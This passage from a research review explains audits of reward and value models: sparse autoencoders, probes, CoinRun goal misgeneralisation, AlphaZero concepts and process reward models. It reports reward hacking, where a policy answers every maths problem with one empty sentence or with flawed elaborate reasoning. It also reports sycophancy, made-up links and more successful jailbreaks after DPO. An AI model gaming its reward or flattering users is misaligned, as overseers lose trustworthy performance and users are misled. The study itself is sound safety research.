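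To measure how much the features capture, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained from Llama-3.2-3B. The features had an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Averaged over the datasets, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

The list also doesn't cover mathematics, coding or other questions with objectively correct answers. The researchers removed these questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. Correctness is the main intended feature on such questions, and this method would probably miss it while finding headings and emojis. This kind of audit is therefore better at finding spurious features than at showing that the intended one is absent.

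The regression doesn't establish why annotators chose as they did. Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down their reasons, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. But Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn a feature that predicts the labels even if that feature didn't influence the annotators.

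To test this, they took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values for the refusal feature, swapped the chosen and rejected labels, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for one trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the other subjects barely changed. Training on the original labels for these pairs had therefore led the reward model to prefer unsafe compliance.

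### The audit of Dolci

A win rate for a whole dataset combines very different situations. If refusals win more often, for example, the data may reward refusing dangerous requests, harmless ones, or both. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked for preferences that depend on context. They studied Dolci, an open preference dataset used to train the OLMo language models, using a Llama-3.1-8B model that had already been trained on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).

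They trained sparse autoencoders on this model's activations instead of on text embeddings. Large dictionaries tend to split one behaviour into many narrow features, so they grouped features that were often active together. For each group of similar prompts and each group of response features, they then computed

Δ = (mean of u for these prompts) − (mean of u for all other prompts),

where u measures how much more active the response features are in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Subtracting the second mean removes patterns that run through the whole dataset. If chosen responses are longer everywhere, for instance, they will activate more features everywhere.

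A second version of the audit starts from the responses. The researchers grouped pairs by the total activity of each feature across both responses, without using the labels, and then checked which side the labels favoured within each group. Grouping pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would have built the result into the groups. The researchers filtered out noise in this version by computing Δ separately on two halves of the data and keeping only the combinations with the same sign in both.

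This split-half check is fairly lenient. A combination with no real effect passes half the time, because two random signs agree that often. A combination whose true effect is twice its standard error in the full data passes about 85% of the time. The check therefore removes some false findings but can't establish that a particular finding is real.

Bhalla and colleagues found stronger evidence by training the model on Dolci with DPO and comparing the feature activity in its responses before and after. Predictions from the response-first audit accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed. Predictions from the prompt-first audit accounted for 58%, perhaps because many of its prompt groups contained only about 0.1% of the data. DPO has no separate reward model, so this experiment connects the data directly to the policy's behaviour.

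The response-first audit also found many pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. After DPO, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the model's refusals) succeeded more often. The researchers saw the same effect in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These models also refused fewer harmless requests than before, so they may have learned to refuse less in general, a broader behaviour than the feature's label suggests.

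Using the prompt-first audit, the researchers found several narrower problems, including flattering replies to speculative physics and made-up web links in answers on sensitive subjects. Both increased after DPO. But the model's scores on general sycophancy tests were already high before DPO and changed only slightly, and the researchers found little sycophancy in Dolci outside the physics examples. A test that averaged over all subjects could easily have missed the increase in flattery about speculative physics.

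### Linear probes

Researchers have also looked for these features inside trained networks. In an early study, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input to which the score is most sensitive. They found that learned rewards often depended on incidental details of the environment. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* examines the language model after RLHF. It uses probes to estimate the feedback implicit in the model's activations and compares these estimates with the true feedback.

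A linear probe takes an activation vector h and predicts whether some property is present:

P(property present) = σ( w·h + b ).

Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. A simpler method sets w to the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it. Either way, someone must choose the property and supply the labels, so researchers can't use a probe to discover a feature nobody has thought of.

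An ordinary reward model's final layer also computes a linear function of h, so the effect of deleting a probed feature there has a simple formula. Suppose the score is r = v·h + c and w has length 1. Deleting the probe's direction replaces h with h − (w·h)w, and the score changes by

−(w·h)(v·w).

If w and v are at right angles, v·w is zero and the deletion has no effect, however accurate the probe. The dot product isn't enough to calculate the effect of a deletion in an earlier layer, because the later layers may transform the direction in complicated ways. Measuring that effect requires deleting the direction and running the rest of the network.

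A probe may also track more than the feature it is named for. Bhalla and colleagues fitted probes to individual kinds of formatting, such as bold text, emojis and tables, and used them to discourage one kind at a time during training. With linear probes, the other kinds declined too, as if each probe measured elaborate style in general. Sparse-autoencoder features affected the other kinds less, but also reduced total formatting less.

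Beigi and colleagues (2026) reportedly found a similar overlap in a reward model, where length exploits and sycophancy exploits occupied nearly the same region of the representation. If so, a probe for one might well detect the other. The overlap alone would not show whether the model's score relies on both.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It encodes the activation h as a much longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from that list:

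f = ReLU( Wₑh + bₑ ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second keeps most features inactive. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest activations. Each column dᵢ of W_d is the direction that feature i adds to the reconstruction.

For a score that is linear in h, this gives an exact breakdown:

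r = constant + Σ fᵢ (v·dᵢ) + v·(h − ĥ).

Each feature contributes to the score its activation times the alignment of its direction with the scoring direction. The last term is the part of the score that the dictionary does not explain.

That part can be large even when the reconstruction looks good, because training penalises errors in every direction while the score depends on only one. If a hidden state had 4,096 dimensions with equal variance, the scoring direction would account for about 0.02% of the variance. A dictionary could then reconstruct 99% of the variance and lose the score completely. Real activations aren't spread so evenly, but the percentage of variance explained still gives no useful bound on the error in the score.

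### A score built from sparse features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the unexplained term by making the sparse features part of the reward model. Its design, SARM, starts with an autoencoder trained on activations from halfway up a Llama 3 model. The researchers used only the last token of each sentence, to capture features of whole passages instead of single words. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once.

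They then discarded the upper half of the language model and computed the score directly from the features:

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ.

Standard training on preference pairs updates the weights wᵢ and the remaining language-model layers, while the encoder stays fixed. GPT-4o labelled each feature based on texts that activated it.

| GPT-4o's label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | One of the activating texts |
|---|---|---|
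| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | A remark about reusable, modular code |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | An offer to answer any other questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A joke about three nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 | Advice to delete evidence of hacking |

The score relies on these features because it is their weighted sum, but the features' labels are less certain. An offer to answer more questions has little to do with ethics, so the second feature may partly track the polite formulas that assistants use. A positive weight on the programming feature also doesn't necessarily favour better programs. If two answers to a coding question activate the feature equally, it adds the same amount to both scores and doesn't affect which is higher.

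A further difficulty is that the encoder stayed fixed while preference training changed the layers that feed into it. The autoencoder's own training encouraged sparse, separate features only on the original language model's activations, so on the new activations a feature may mix meanings that used to be separate. The labels are still current, because Zhang and colleagues wrote them after preference training.

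In one test, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of a single safety feature. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for all other responses. Because the formula gives a weight no effect where its feature is inactive, this result shows that the feature was active mainly where they wanted it to be. However, the test grouped the rejected responses to safety prompts with all responses to other prompts, so a rise in scores for the rejected safety responses could have gone unnoticed.

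Making the reward model interpretable did not obviously reduce its accuracy. The version built from half of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model nearly twice its size. It scored 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained encoder, and 71.5 with an autoencoder trained on all tokens. The two smaller versions, built from a 3-billion-parameter model, scored 62.5 and 64.2. Isolating the effect of sparse features on accuracy would require putting an ordinary scoring layer on the same half of the network and training it on the same data.

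In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used existing autoencoders and left the language model unchanged. For each feature, they took the fraction of chosen responses that activated it and subtracted the fraction of rejected responses that did. They selected the 128 features with the highest differences and the 128 with the lowest, then measured how far the hidden state pointed in each feature's direction. A small network turned these 256 measurements into a score.

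With about 1,000 training examples per task, SparseRM was more accurate on truthfulness than all the other reward models tested, and more accurate than most of them on two safety datasets. It had less than 1% as many trainable parameters as they did. An unmodified language model therefore already represents much of what separates good responses from bad ones on these tasks. This fits Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models inherit values from pretraining.

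SparseRM is harder to interpret than SARM, though. A hidden state usually has a nonzero component along a feature's direction even when the feature is inactive, and the small network can combine these components nonlinearly. The 256 features therefore don't have fixed weights that one could read as preferences. One also can't infer from them what an ordinary reward model relies on, because ordinary training may use other features or change the representation.

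### Safety features and altered data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, worked with ordinary reward models. They trained two, from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs that mostly concerned safety. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the reward models' activations and gave each feature the score

s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C).

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the feature's total activation over all chosen and all rejected responses, respectively, and C is the average total across features. Without C, a feature active only in a single chosen response would get the highest possible score of 1. The researchers then had GPT-4o rate the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and kept the 32 with the top rating.

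To test the selection, they used these features to rank the training pairs by how much safer the chosen response appeared than the rejected one. They then swapped the labels of the top-ranked pairs and trained new reward models. The results for the smaller model, with 5% of the labels swapped, were as follows:

| Pairs with swapped labels | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
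| Random pairs | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Pairs selected by the reward model's own scores | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Pairs selected by the 32 features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Swapping the labels on 0.5% of the pairs, or about 500, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the lowest-ranked 4% of pairs. Safety accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Removing more pairs gave no further improvement.

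These experiments show that the features can be used to find the pairs that teach a reward model about safety but have little effect on ordinary chat. They don't show that the original reward model computed its score from these features, because a good safety classifier of another kind might have found many of the same pairs.

The top-ranked feature also has a puzzling label. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But the chosen responses are supposed to be the safe ones, and the feature's score of +0.59 means its total activation was almost four times as high in them as in the rejected responses, or more. Perhaps the feature tracks responses that name a harm in order to object to it. In that case GPT-4o identified the subject but missed that the responses object to it, which is what matters for safety.

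Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's safety ratings with people's on 500 random features. The ratings were identical for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points on the five-point scale. Because GPT-4o and the people judged the same activating texts, their agreement means that GPT-4o rates these texts much as a person does. It doesn't show that a label predicts when the feature will be active on new text.

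### Testing the labels and the dictionaries

Movva and colleagues' fidelity measure tests feature descriptions on new text, but a description can pass with a weak correlation. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is significant, and a description at that threshold accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the feature. The average fidelity was 0.33. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed, compared with 4.9 when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, an older way of finding directions in data. Sparse features are clearly easier to describe than principal components, but many of the descriptions are rough.

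Movva and colleagues advise treating the descriptions as a starting point and reading pairs across a range of feature values. Reading only the strongest examples can be misleading, because weaker activations may come from a different kind of text.

They also trained two autoencoders on HH-RLHF with different random seeds. Most features in one had a counterpart in the other with a similar description, and the same was true when they changed the embedding model. This is encouraging, but they matched the features by their descriptions, and two features with similar descriptions may not be active on the same pairs. For Community Alignment, a dictionary of 32 gave 24 distinct features and one of 128 gave 72, but across the datasets larger dictionaries didn't predict preferences any better. The researcher therefore partly chooses how finely an audit divides up people's preferences.

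Testing whether a labelled feature affects the score requires an intervention on the reward model itself. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such tests on a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. With 32,000 features in each of six layers, deleting them one at a time would have taken too long. The post's author first estimated every feature's effect from gradients, using

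change in score when feature i is deleted ≈ −fᵢ · ∂r/∂fᵢ,

and averaged the gradient over four steps for a better approximation. Only the 300 features with the largest estimates then went through actual deletion.

Several of the resulting hypotheses held up when the author edited responses by hand. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, and so did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Web addresses lowered the score so much that a made-up link scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Most of these features look like patterns picked up from the training data.

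Deleting the features usually undid only part of the effect. For web addresses, the gap remained even after the author deleted the top five features, which responded to separate pieces such as "https" and the slashes. The rest could come from other features, other layers, or the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. The author also couldn't change the score as expected using features that seemed to represent famous names and films, and later suspected that these features responded to items in a list.

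A commenter on *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* asked whether the same features could have been found without an autoencoder, by reading high-scoring responses and editing them by hand. The author replied that sparse features help to isolate an effect because they show what else an edit has changed. The paper does not directly compare the two approaches, so it is unclear how much the autoencoder adds.

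A feature's effect may also differ between reward models. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining the internals of reward models, reports that a Skywork model penalised confident wording and formatting, while ArmoRM rewarded both. Each test used only two pairs, so the result justifies little more than repeating a causal check on every reward model.

### Following "I don't know" from the data to the score

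Expressions of ignorance make a good example of a full audit, because evidence exists at every stage and all of it concerns HH-RLHF.

Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points, with length held constant. A commenter on the LessWrong post found a similar pattern with a much simpler method, searching the training pairs for the exact words "I don't know". The phrase appeared only in the rejected response in 230 pairs and only in the chosen response in 165, so the response containing it lost 58% of the time. A reward model that used only this phrase would fit these pairs best by subtracting log(230/165), or about 0.33, from the reward of a response containing it.

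The label "Expresses uncertainty or deflects" includes both claiming not to know something that any assistant should know and admitting ignorance of something that nobody could know. Annotators have good reason to penalise the first but not the second. To find out which one the feature tracks, an auditor would sort a sample of the pairs by whether the question had a known answer and compare the feature's values and win rates in the two groups.

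The causal check uses the reward model from the post. One of its features was active on statements such as "I don't know". In the pair shown, deleting the feature raised the chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response's score didn't change, because the feature wasn't active there. The chosen response's score therefore relied on the feature more than the word count would suggest. A change of 1.23 points multiplies the predicted odds of winning by about 3.4, compared with 1.4 for a change of 0.33. But the author was looking at the pairs where deletion had the largest effect, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

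Editing the response gives a second check that doesn't depend on the dictionary. On a prompt where "I don't know" was the intended answer, "I don't know" scored lower than both a statement that Paris is the capital of France and a joke about the user's mother. Deleting the feature raised the score of "I don't know" but did not close the gap. Some of the difference arose because responses with a full stop scored higher, so an auditor would have to end every version with one before comparing them.

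The evidence so far shows that this reward model penalises "I don't know", sometimes heavily. Whether the penalty is spurious depends on the question, so the final test needs two sets of prompts, one that the assistant should be able to answer and one that it shouldn't be expected to answer. On each set, the auditor would compare the scores for "I don't know" and a confident wrong answer, before and after deleting the feature. If the confident wrong answer scores higher on both sets, and deleting the feature reverses the order, the feature penalises honesty. If the feature is active only on prompts the assistant should be able to answer, it tracks unhelpfulness and "I don't know" is the wrong label for it.

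## Value models in games, reasoning and language models

A value model learns from its own policy's attempts and only has to predict the average return from the states the policy visits. It can therefore learn different features than a reward model does, even when both serve the same task.

A feature gains weight if it improves the value model's predictions on the training states, whether or not it causes the reward. Suppose an agent earns a reward for touching a coin, and the coin always lies beside a wall at the end of the level. The wall predicts the reward as well as the coin does, so a value model can rely on the wall without error until someone moves the coin.

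A value also depends on time. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a coin 100 steps away is worth 0.90 of a coin collected now, and one 300 steps away is worth 0.74, so the value model has to estimate how much of the level remains. A value depends on the policy's behaviour too, so an accurate value model should stop responding to obstacles once the policy has learned to jump over all of them.

### CoinRun and the coin that moved

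CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The coin was worth 10 points, was the only source of reward, and was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. In testing, the researchers put the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

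In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than the reward it was trained on. The reward is correct but the policy scores badly on it, whereas in reward hacking the policy scores well in a way the designers did not intend.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so counting coins can be misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study attributes the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. Langosco and colleagues' agent also did slightly better than a baseline that treats the coin as invisible.

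Randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss the coin far less often in testing, and more randomisation helped further. That 2% was 2,000 of the 100,000 levels, and in those levels running to the end often earned nothing. Like preference pairs in which two features disagree, these cases kept producing errors that the agent could correct by relying on the coin but not by relying on the wall. The coin's position doesn't have to vary across the whole level. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins placed anywhere.

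A small amount of variation helped less in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in testing, wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner still took the mouse most of the way to the cheese, so it lost little reward.

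In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour instead of shape. The training reward did not favour colour or shape.

A fourth game shows how a feature can be valuable in training and lose that value later. The agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so nearly every key led to a reward. In testing, keys were twice as common as chests, but the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. An accurate value model would have assigned an extra key a high value in training and often no value in testing.

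### A policy and a critic that generalise differently

PPO trains a policy and a critic together, and in CoinRun they failed to generalise in different ways. Langosco and colleagues compared the values the critic gave to 950 images from various stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In maps of the pixels that most affected the value, the end wall was highlighted at least as strongly as the coin, although the researchers note that the coin might still have had some influence.

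They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally be. In all 114 cases the agent walked through the wall and continued to the right, whereas a policy pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped at that spot or come back to it. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

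Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy and the critic have different inductive biases. But the two share most of their network, and their training targets differ, which could explain much of the result. The policy only has to pick the best action, which in training was nearly always moving right. The critic has to predict how soon the reward will come from each state, so it needs a landmark. Its low values beyond the wall are also extrapolation, because no agent had been there in training.

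PPO uses the critic only during training, and the deployed policy picks its actions without it. Someone who inspects a critic and finds that it values the coin correctly therefore can't be sure that the policy will go to the coin.

### Inside a CoinRun critic

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, examined another network trained on CoinRun. It was trained for about 2 billion steps and failed in only one level out of 200. The network took in a small image of the game and produced both the value and the probabilities of the agent's actions.

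The researchers broke down the value into contributions from a hidden layer. If A(x) is the layer's activations on image x, and F computes the value from them, the contributions are

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The integral averages the sensitivity of the value to each activation as all the activations grow from zero to their actual levels. The contributions add up exactly to F(A(x)) − F(0), so nothing is left unexplained, at least relative to the zero baseline. The researchers then grouped the layer's channels by their contributions, which gave features for coins, buzzsaws and moving enemies.

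This breakdown also explained some sudden errors. The value once jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. Another time it dropped from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

Hilton and colleagues tested the features by editing the weights so that the next layer no longer received one feature's direction. They ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed.

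| Network | Failed on a buzzsaw | Failed on an enemy moving left | Failed on an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits were well targeted. Failures on right-moving enemies also rose after the second edit, but this may be because enemies can change direction. When the game made buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed on them in 32.2% of levels. Removing the feature caused only about 39% as many failures, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The researchers found the features through the value output but tested them by measuring the policy's behaviour. This worked because both outputs depend on the same layer, but it shows more directly that the policy relies on the features than that the critic does.

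When features are correlated, it is harder to interpret how much each one contributes to the predicted value. Hilton and colleagues give the example of a value that should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, where a coin and a long wall always appear together. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, and make the same predictions. This may explain why their critic responded to a coin-like shape while the critic in Langosco and colleagues' experiment hardly responded to coins. The two networks differed in design, training time and version of the game, and neither set of levels determined how much each feature should contribute.

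Hilton and colleagues also proposed a *diversity hypothesis*. It holds that a network usually develops features people can make sense of at some level of abstraction when its training data varies enough at that level, and usually doesn't when the data varies too little. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features were in the layer that located objects. To test the hypothesis, they varied the number of game levels used for training and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how many features made sense. The averages were as follows.

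| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All of these networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training success did not reveal the difference. In the network trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly as the agent advanced, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and its features detected irrelevant background objects. The background does predict the return in training if it identifies the level.

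The judges could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smooth the value was, and the researchers stopped the evaluations once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven. Diversity in one respect also doesn't help with features that vary in another. The agent in Langosco and colleagues' experiment was trained on 100,000 different layouts, but the coin was at the end in all of them.

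### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network outputs a value, which predicts the result of the game, and a probability for each move. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in the network at many points during a million training steps. They took concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. For each concept, layer and stage of training, they fitted a sparse linear probe to up to 100,000 positions from human games.

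Many concepts became easier to predict from about 32,000 training steps, around when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing rapidly. After 64,000 steps, a probe halfway through the network accounted for over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. A second training run developed similarly. The probes did less well on several concepts involving pawns, perhaps because they had to use few activations, which penalises features spread over many squares.

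Some concepts, including threats, were easiest to predict from an early layer and much harder to predict from later ones. The network may use them as intermediate steps and then discard them, or store them in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Either way, a search limited to the last layer would miss them.

McGrath and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts AlphaZero's value output from human chess concepts. Early in training, material (the balance of pieces) was the main predictor, and king safety and mobility became important only relatively late. The formula's weights show how closely each concept tracks the value during training, but they don't show that the network computes its value from those concepts. Positions with a safer king often have other advantages too, and McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

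In all 12 extreme prediction errors where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish extends its search during exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't have to account for such captures. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for them. The features a value model needs therefore depend on the rest of the system as well as on the game.

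### Process reward models under optimisation

A process reward model scores a solution step by step. Despite the name, some process reward models are value models. According to *Reward Under Attack*, after each step a Skywork model estimates the probability of eventual success, and the last estimate is the score for the whole solution. A Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score is the score for the whole solution.

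The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, with one of these scores as the only reward. When the Skywork model provided the score, the average rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3–4%. When the Qwen model provided it, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

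The policy exploited different weaknesses in the two scorers. With Skywork, it wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. With Qwen, it answered every problem with the same sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistakes, and adding steps can't raise a score set by the lowest-scoring step. A policy that can't solve the problem therefore scores highest by writing as little as possible.

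To measure how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the researchers had solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The starting policy scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472, so style accounted for 0.169 of the gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy hardly improved, so it wasn't a gain in correct reasoning either. It may have come from the kinds of steps that successful solutions tend to contain.

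Rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed their scores, lowering them by an average of 0.02 for a larger Skywork model and 0.01 for the Qwen model. This test gave little sign that either model relied on style, which suggests that a behavioural test on ordinary text can miss a weakness that optimisation later exploits. The comparison isn't exact, because the policy was trained against the smaller Skywork model. Removing the question and leaving only the solution did expose a weakness in both models, because the average score fell by just 0.20 for Skywork and 0.07 for Qwen. Both could therefore give high scores even when the input didn't include the problem being solved.

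The stagnant accuracy is harder to interpret. Such a small model can solve very few AIME problems, so even a perfect reward might have improved it only slowly. A comparison run that rewarded correct answers would show how much improvement was possible. The collapse against the Qwen model is a failure even without this comparison, because the policy never attempts a solution.

### Good reasoning or finished solutions

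Researchers can also use rewards to search for features of good reasoning inside a language model. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement-learning runs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions and looked for features that separated the two groups.

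The silhouette score, which measures how well two groups separate, is near 0 when they overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. The two groups of solutions scored 0.005 using all 16,384 features, and 0.79 after only the features that individually distinguished the groups were kept and projected onto a map. A high score was likely in the second case because those features were selected for separating the same solutions that were then scored.

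Several controls tested what the features might be tracking. A classifier that used only words and short phrases, not activations, separated high-reward from low-reward solutions with an AUC of 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out texts. Another reached 0.70 using just three signs of a complete solution: its length, whether the reasoning section was closed, and whether it contained a boxed final answer. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and that difference alone gives an AUC of 0.65.

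Nagilla and colleagues conclude that completeness largely explains the separation. Their controls support a weaker claim. The word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and the phrases that mark an answer, so the texts also differed in other ways. These could include the subject of the problem, its difficulty or the quality of the reasoning. The estimate of 0.70 was also imprecise, with a spread of 0.20 across the test splits.

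They also tried an existing sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text, but none of its features met their threshold for distinguishing the groups. This suggests that the clusters depended on training an autoencoder on these particular solutions. It doesn't show that filtering by reward was necessary, because an autoencoder trained on unfiltered solutions of the same kind might have found the same clusters.

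A value model can legitimately rely on completeness, since a solution that breaks off before the answer will usually fail. But it would be a mistake to label this feature "good reasoning" and expect it to distinguish a sound proof from a finished but wrong one. About 690 of the low-reward solutions contained a boxed answer, and comparing only these with the high-reward solutions would remove much of the confound from completeness.

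### Value neurons in language models

A language model trained to solve problems may also represent its own chance of success. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical motivation for this. In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the best policy satisfies

log π(a|s) = ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / τ,

where Q is the value of taking action a in state s, V is the value of the state, and τ sets how random the policy is. They reason that a capable policy may therefore contain information about value. But the formula involves only the difference between Q and V, and adding the same amount to both leaves the policy unchanged. As with the CoinRun policy, choosing well requires knowing which action is better, and this doesn't require knowing how good the situation is. Whether language models represent V is thus an empirical question.

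The researchers trained a small network to predict from a model's hidden state whether the model would eventually answer correctly. They then removed the hidden-state coordinates with the smallest weights from the network's input. The predictions stayed about as accurate with less than 1% of the coordinates left. The researchers call these remaining coordinates *value neurons*.

Before the models had written anything, the value neurons' predictions had an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks, so the neurons may partly track how hard a question looks. At the end of the response, the AUC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the hidden state may also reflect whether the solution reached an answer, the same confound as in Nagilla and colleagues' data.

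As a causal test, Xu and colleagues zeroed 1% of the coordinates in a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems. They repeated this for layers 2 to 5 and compared several ways of choosing the coordinates.

| Coordinates set to zero | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random | 74.6% |
| Most important for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
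| Largest weights | 71.6% |
| Chosen by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 65.8% |

In a further test on layer 2, removing the value neurons lowered accuracy by 38 to 40 points on two mathematics benchmarks and by 16 points on science questions. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other, so the damage was concentrated in reasoning tasks. The researchers also removed coordinates known for disrupting language models in other ways, which lowered accuracy on the two mathematics benchmarks by at most 9.4 and 11.4 points.

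These controls make it unlikely that removing an arbitrary 1% of the coordinates would do the same harm, but they don't establish that the model uses the coordinates as estimates of value. A coordinate that carries information essential to solving the problem would also predict success, and removing it would also ruin the answers. The contrast with factual recall could also arise because small errors have more chances to build up in a long derivation than in a short answer. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and that a probe trained on other responses might select different ones. A more specific test would raise or lower the supposed value signal without damaging the model's ability to reason, and check whether the model became more or less likely to abandon an approach.

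They also looked for coordinates that track changes in value, which they call dopamine neurons after those in the brain. To estimate the change over a paragraph, they had the model complete the solution many times from before it and from after it, and compared the success rates. They then trained a probe on these changes and used it to choose among four candidate continuations at each paragraph. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. The probe used whichever layer worked best, which may have inflated the gain somewhat. Choosing among four candidates also applies much weaker optimisation pressure than the reinforcement learning in *Reward Under Attack*, so the result doesn't show that this score could safely serve as a training reward.

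## Removing a feature and seeing what replaces it

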